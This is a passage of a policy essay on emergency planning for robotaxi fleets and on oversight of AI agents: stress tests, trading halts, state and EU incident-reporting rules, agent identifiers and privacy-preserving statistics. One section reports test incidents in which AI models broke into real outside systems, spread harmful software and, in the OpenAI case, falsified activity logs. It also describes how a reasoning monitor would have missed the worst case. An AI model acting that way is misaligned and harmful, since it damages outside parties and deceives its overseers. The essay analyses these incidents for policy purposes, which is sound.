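A drill can reveal that a hotline doesn't work before anyone needs it. San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans, consult the city about them, and test them in tabletop exercises and sometimes on the road. Companies' duties would grow with their fleets. Lurie wants companies to do this before they launch or expand, and EVwire quotes the line "Prove it before you deploy it" from the letter. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company could handle an earthquake. The Voice of San Francisco (2026) reports that a federal bill announced in July 2026 would require better communication with first responders in emergencies.

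A stress test can specify the strain on a system without specifying its cause. For example, a regulator might require a company to show, on a day the company doesn't choose, that it can cope with five times the usual number of requests for an hour, or with a tenth of its cars losing their connection. Many different disasters would produce those strains, whereas an exercise based on one scenario, such as an earthquake at rush hour, prepares people for that scenario.

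Bank supervisors also use reverse stress tests, in which a bank assumes it has collapsed and works out what could have caused it. If the invented taxi company ran one, it would find that its help desk fails at just over twice the normal load. Its managers could ask what might push the load that high, and within a few minutes they would probably think of power cuts, fireworks, floods and a faulty update.

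A company can prepare for an announced drill by calling in extra staff, and a realistic drill on public streets causes some of the disruption it is meant to prevent. Simulating the requests avoids the disruption but won't show whether a tow truck can get through.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have long acted on a symptom without knowing its cause. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The two shorter halts don't apply late in the afternoon. Regulators introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. The halts took effect four times in March 2020 as COVID-19 spread, although nobody had written a rule about pandemics.

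An automatic halt can work before anyone knows what went wrong. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one important futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices there began to recover. Investigators published their explanation almost five months later.

Thresholds can also worsen the problem they are meant to contain. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt at a 5% fall and a full closure at 7%. Both took effect on two of the first four trading days, and many analysts think investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The authorities then dropped the scheme.

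For a taxi fleet, the symptom could be the average wait for remote help. In the example with ten assistants, the wait passes two minutes when 40 cars are in the queue, 8 minutes after requests surge. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged, by which time the invented fleet would have 275 cars waiting. Unlike a suspended share, a suspended taxi can do harm while it waits, because it takes up road space and may have a passenger inside. In a fleet halt, cars should therefore accept no new trips and park at the nearest suitable place. If they all drove back to the depot, they would cross more dark intersections and send more requests.

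A company could also keep the wait below the threshold by rushing its assistants. One wrong answer from an assistant sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin, so the regulator would have to check a sample of the answers as well as their speed.

### Detailed rules and general duties

The two-minute and 30-second limits are detailed rules. A company knows what it has to do and can budget for it, and an official can check with a clock. But a company that answers the phone in 20 seconds and has nobody to send can comply and still leave a car blocking the entrance to a fire station.

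A general duty sets the aim and leaves the method open. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to ensure their workers' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Parliament passed the Act after an official committee found that hundreds of detailed regulations had left gaps and encouraged people to think of safety as the inspectors' job. The duty also covers newly invented machines. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

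California's driverless car rules also let the regulator act on some general grounds, including "unreasonable risk". Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after recent incidents, saying its cars posed an "imminent hazard". A regulator that could act only on listed faults might have had to write a new rule first.

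Companies can fairly object that, under a general duty, they learn what they should have done only after something has gone wrong, when almost any accident looks foreseeable. A small company may overspend on lawyers or stay out of the market. Officials can also apply the duty differently to different companies.

The British system reduces this problem with approved codes of practice. Following the code gives a company good evidence that it met its duty, but a company that departs from it can still show that its own method was just as safe. For driverless fleets, such a code could set the limits on response times, to supplement a general duty to keep the fleet from obstructing emergency services. The regulator could also require each company to record in advance which emergencies it considered, which it set aside and why. An inspector could then judge the company on what it knew at the time.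 Waymo would have had to explain in its record why a confirmation system designed for a small fleet was still suitable for a large one.

### What to write down in advance

A regulator that can't describe the emergency can still describe its symptoms and the response. For a taxi fleet, the plan might look like this:

| To settle in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The average wait for remote help passes two minutes, or 20 of a company's cars have each stood in traffic for two minutes within one square mile |
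| First action | No new trips in the area; cars park where they block nobody |
| Who decides | The company's system, automatically; local emergency officials can also order it |
| If the connection fails | Each car does the same by itself after a fixed time |
| Reserve | Enough staff and tow trucks to clear a stated share of the fleet within an hour |
| Evidence | The company saves the location and length of every stop, the length of the queue and the number of staff on duty |
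| Restart | A tenth of the cars return first, and the rest follow if the queue stays short |

The thresholds are guesses, and the regulator would need the evidence in the table to see how often they cause needless halts and adjust them. California's new immobilisation reports leave out cars that drive off by themselves, so they would probably have covered no more than the 63 or so retrievals on 20 December.

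The plan should also let a company act before any trigger is met. Waymo followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before heavy rain reached San Francisco on 18 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). It paused the service at about 11 a.m. At least two cars still got stuck. That was far fewer than in December, but the storm was different and may have been an easier test.

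Regulators can easily neglect the restart rule while few people depend on driverless taxis. Some San Franciscans want the cars off the streets during every big event. Smith accepts this as a short-term answer in some situations, but points out that night cleaners still have to get home and emergency room technicians have to reach the hospital. A long halt will do more harm as more people give up their own cars for these taxis, and a regulator may hesitate to order a halt without a plan for ending it.

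## Do these tools work for general-purpose AI and AI agents?

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, translating and writing software. An AI agent uses such a model to take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision, for example by searching the web, running programs and sending emails. Like robotaxis, agents change with updates and meet situations that no test covered. But agents often have none of the features that let regulators monitor a robotaxi fleet: limited conditions of use, visible accidents, countable miles, and a single company that runs the fleet and can repair or stop every car.

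### A robotaxi and an agent compared

| | Robotaxi | AI agent | What still works for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Permitted streets, speeds and weather | Any task a user sets, with any tool the agent can reach | Enforced limits on tools, accounts and spending |
| Harm | Collisions leave damage and witnesses | Errors can look like ordinary human mistakes | Incident reports for visible harm, checks of sampled work for the rest |
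| Exposure | Miles | Tasks that take seconds or days | Rates and statistical alarms within one type of task |
| Operator | One company with a permit | Model developer, app maker, business customer and user may all differ | Separate duties for each company |
| Recall | The company can update or stop every car | Possible for a hosted model, impossible for a downloaded one | Quick withdrawal of hosted models, more evidence before a download release |

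*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that risk management normally starts by defining a system's intended use and boundaries. This is hard for general-purpose models because what they can do depends on the prompt, the connected tools and the surrounding software. Limits on permissions can partly replace an operational design domain. For example, a company might let an agent prepare payments of up to $500 to existing suppliers and use ordinary software to block everything else. Its engineers could write a safety case for that arrangement, though not for everything the underlying model might do.

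Harm from an agent can build up without any single event that looks like an incident. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had one of its Claude models run an office vending machine. The agent found drinks that the staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. By the end of the month the machine had lost money, but as with the missed cancers, somebody had to add up the results to see it.

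Exposure is harder to define for agents than for cars. Suppose an old version of an agent does a million tasks with 10 actions each and takes 50 unauthorised actions. A new version does a million tasks with 100 actions each and takes 200 unauthorised actions. The new version's rate of unauthorised actions is four times as high per task but 60% lower per action. A regulator would have to choose the unit of exposure in advance. It would also have to compare similar tasks, because people give harder work to a more capable agent. The cumulative sum then works as it does for taxis.

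A robotaxi has a number plate and an operator with a permit, but several parties may be involved when an AI agent causes harm. One company may have trained the model, another built the product, a third connected the product to its own accounts, and a user set the task. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem". They point out that the makers of the tools an agent uses often fall outside the EU AI Act's main categories, although those tools help determine what the agent can do.

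If a model runs on its developer's computers, recall is easier than it is for cars, because the developer can replace or withdraw the model for everyone at once. This also makes correlated failure more likely, since thousands of products may use the same faulty version. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy and no authority can recall it. Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo its actions either, so unlike with most cars, the harm may continue after the model stops. For example, a payment it made may be impossible to recover.

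### What governments can see now

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop proposed that governments combine three kinds of information. Integration and usage data show which products contain a model and how much people use them. Application data show what people do with those products. Incident data record harm and its effects.

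Each kind of data is much less useful without the others. For example, regulators cannot turn a count of incidents into a rate without usage data.

Governments currently see little of the first two kinds except what companies choose to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, presents cases of malicious use that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas such as fraud, surveillance and cyber operations. The company says it shared intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate". Officials can learn about new kinds of misuse from such cases, but they can't work out how common misuse is, because the cases are only a selection.

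*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and found that 15 already have commercial technology behind them. That finding assumes that the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a state that has strong technical capabilities and runs the model itself. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person who rated seven of the methods agreed exactly on five.

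### Reporting duties in three states and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and death or injury results.
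- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through specified conduct such as an unsupervised cyberattack.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

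New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition but set a shorter deadline. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers the most capable ones, those with "systemic risk", and defines incidents more broadly.

| | Deadline for a report | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
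| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | August 2025, when the Act's duties for these models began |

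All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code also calls for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

In the three states, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly summarize for the state any assessment of such risks from their internal use of models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires them to file disclosure statements from 2027, and to publish frameworks and hire independent auditors from 2028. New York dropped audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

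The EU code is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. A company that refuses still has a duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents, but it is unclear how it will meet that duty.

No company or authority appears to have published an incident filing under any of these rules. California takes reports through a confidential portal, which both developers and the public can use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state exempts these reports from its public records law, but its yearly anonymised summaries begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois's first summary is due by January 2029. At a hearing in August 2026, the state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reports. In February 2026, the watchdog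 group Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required, according to Fortune (2026), but this accusation is not an incident report.

### Four incidents during tests at Anthropic

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models under test broke into real outside systems. An outside partner had built the tests, which measured hacking ability on simulated targets, and nobody had asked the models to attack a real organisation. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

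Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records, and only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases. The search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set in which the models also had internet access. Staff noticed that set in August, while preparing records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and the company found nothing else as serious.

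These numbers also illustrate the problem of exposure. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower, but most of the added transcripts came from work where a break-in was never likely. The useful rate is incidents divided by the number of test runs that had a live connection.

#### Which duties applied

California's duty probably did not apply. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. A state official said at the August hearing that OpenAI's incident also "did not meet the threshold", and Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

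KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a further reason but states it too broadly, saying that the law excludes safety tests. The exclusion applies only to deception, and only in a test designed to elicit it. If a model had escaped from a hacking test and someone had been hurt, the developer would have had to report it. In OpenAI's case, an outside investigation found that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs during a hacking test, so the state could arguably have treated that as reportable deception. The state would still have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

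The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would have made little difference even if those laws had been in force, because both states define an incident almost as California does. A shorter deadline only speeds up reports of incidents that meet the definition. NHTSA requires a report of every driverless crash likely to cause more than $1,000 in property damage, while California's damage threshold for AI is $1 billion.

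The EU code is the most likely to have applied, since a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if nobody is hurt. Anthropic would have had to judge whether each breach was serious and whether the code covered the model involved. One of the models was a research model for internal use, and another was an early version of a later product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) interprets the EU's incident duty as applying throughout a model's life, which would include tests before release. But even a five-day deadline starts only when the company learns that its model was involved, and Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August.

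#### What the investigation added

Anthropic's first account of the incidents understated its models' fault. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence and concluded that the models had discounted clear signs that the targets were real and had acted recklessly to finish the task. An authority that closed the case based on the July account would have recorded the configuration error but missed the fault in the models.

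The company also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. Another type, which examines a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst case because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. A regulator relying on such a monitor would have the same problem as one relying on a robotaxi's own description of what it had hit.

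METR is now investigating, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Its investigation at OpenAI was narrower: it covered 18 days and, under the agreed terms, did not examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. In both cases the company decided what the investigators could see, whereas the NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's permission.

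### Oversight that stops at release, or starts there

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act gives authorities most of their information before a model reaches the market. A developer notifies the AI Office when it expects a model to cross the threshold for systemic risk, submits its safety framework, and delivers a report on the model by the time of release. This information may be accurate at that point, but much of an agent's risk comes from the tools and permissions that other companies give it later, which can change even if the model doesn't.

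The Act does impose duties after release. Providers of high-risk systems will need monitoring plans under Article 72, developers must report serious incidents, and authorities can demand documents and investigate. But it lacks a routine flow of information about what agents are doing. An incident report also requires a causal link to the model, which is hard to establish when the evidence is spread over several companies. And the AI Office has few people to look for problems itself. It had 125 staff for all its work in late 2025, while METR had 30, working mostly on evaluating the risks of agents.

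Kwon and Casper examine how companies use models internally before release. A company may use its most capable model for months to write software or do research, with fewer safeguards and more access than any customer gets. Rules that start at release don't apply during that time. A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is a clear example of this gap, because its enforcement applies only when a company releases a system to others. Outsiders also have no way to notice what is happening, since there are no customers to complain.

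The California and New York laws cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper find the coverage limited. Companies review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the business, but neither law defines "extensively". The state receives summaries of risk assessments without the underlying data and has no independent way to check them. An internal model can also change daily between quarterly summaries.

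Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as use for real work, which excludes a model still under development. A rule about internal deployment might therefore have missed the Anthropic incidents too, because they happened in tests. A duty that depends on what a model did, wherever it was running, would avoid this problem.

### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a label that an agent presents when it deals with a website or another service. It might give the company running the agent, the model version and an address for complaints, with a digital signature to prevent forgery. Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. The EU code includes methods of identifying systems in its list of possible safeguards but doesn't require any of these methods.

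Suppose one version of a shopping agent starts ordering everything twice, and 500 shops each see a few odd orders. If the agent has an identifier, the shops can report the same version number, the developer can find the fault, and a regulator can count the affected orders. The identifier would show whether separate incidents involve the same system, which is the question Ferrario raised about hospitals.

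Identifiers work much less well against an agent that is out of control or that someone is using for crime. The models that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials and were unlikely to have presented a valid identifier. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's own tests. Services could refuse every visitor without an identifier, but people would then have to prove that they weren't agents, which would make anonymous use of the web much harder. A better rule would require identifiers only for sensitive actions such as payments. The identifier should name the operator but not the user. An authority could obtain the user's name from the operator through a court.

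### Incident reporting run by a regulator

Incident reporting needs the least new technology of these proposals, and the 2026 incidents are a strong reason to widen it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has also asked the state to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that existing disclosure rules did not cover OpenAI's incident, which the company disclosed voluntarily.

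California's emergency office replies that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since a lost employee laptop, for example, isn't evidence about a model. A narrower rule could require a report whenever a model gains access to an outside system without the owner's permission, whether during use or testing and whether or not anyone is harmed. This rule would cover all four Anthropic incidents and the attack on Hugging Face.

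The regulator would have to prevent a flood of trivial reports. It could require a report within 72 hours when a model gets into an outside system, and a quarterly count of serious attempts that safeguards blocked. It should also take reports from victims, who may notice first, and give researchers at the companies the kind of protection pilots get when they report to NASA. A duty to search the logs matters as much as the deadline, because a company that never searches them would have no incidents to report.

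Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold incident reports from the authority, because the date, model version and type of harm reveal little about how a company trains its models. Publishing the reports requires more care, since details of an attack could help others repeat it. SB 53 already lets the state keep reports confidential. But the number of reports should still be public, and California could publish it every quarter without endangering anyone.

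### Usage statistics that protect privacy

Conversations with an AI model can include medical worries, legal problems and business plans, so giving a regulator the transcripts would reveal far more personal information than a taxi's trip log does. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

A company can instead publish totals. Anthropic described one system for this, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises conversations, groups similar ones and removes groups with too few users. Analysts can then learn, without reading anyone's questions, that people often ask for help with tax forms, for example.

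Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a published total can reveal about any one person. The company counts each user at most once and adds random noise to the total before releasing it. With one common setting, in which the noise has a typical size of 10, adding or removing any one person changes the probability of any published result by no more than about a tenth. The published figure will be within 30 of the true one about 95% of the time. An error of 30 hardly matters if 40,000 people used agents to make payments, but it makes the figure useless if 12 people used them to attack power stations. Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee, so the regulator can't keep asking for new breakdowns.

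Regulators can therefore use usage statistics as the denominator when calculating rates of common harms, and to see where agents are spreading. To find rare, dangerous uses, they still need the company's own monitoring and incident reports. Companies could also define "user" or "task" in ways that make them look better, so an auditor would need to check the counts inside the company. Figures for individual customers are commercially sensitive, but totals by industry should rarely be.

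### Small developers and open models

Filing an incident report costs little, but searching for incidents may be expensive. At an assumed five cents per transcript, the second stage of Anthropic's search would have cost $460,000. A ten-person company couldn't afford that, though it would also have far fewer transcripts. The three state laws spare small companies by applying to developers of very large models and reserving most duties for those with high revenue. Gardhouse and colleagues object that a small company can also build or run a dangerous agent. A reasonable compromise is to require every company to report any serious incident it knows about, but to require systematic searches only from companies that have many users or whose agents have powerful permissions.

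Strict monitoring of hosted models may push some users towards models they can download. Many would have good reasons, such as keeping patient records inside a hospital, and outside researchers need open models to study how they work. Criminals would switch to avoid oversight. Once a model is downloaded, its developer has no usage logs to search and can't repair the copy. Ansari finds that further training can remove built-in safeguards, although controls on outside platforms can survive.

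Regulators would then have to watch the places where agents act. A bank can limit automated payments whatever model requests them, and a software repository can check new uploads. Companies that rent out computing power can keep records of large customers, though these records don't cover models that people run on their own computers. Since nobody can reverse the release of weights, it also makes sense to ask for more evidence beforehand. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service for several months and publish the weights only if its incident record is good. That record would show how the model behaves with its safeguards in place, but it would provide much less evidence of what people could do after removing them.
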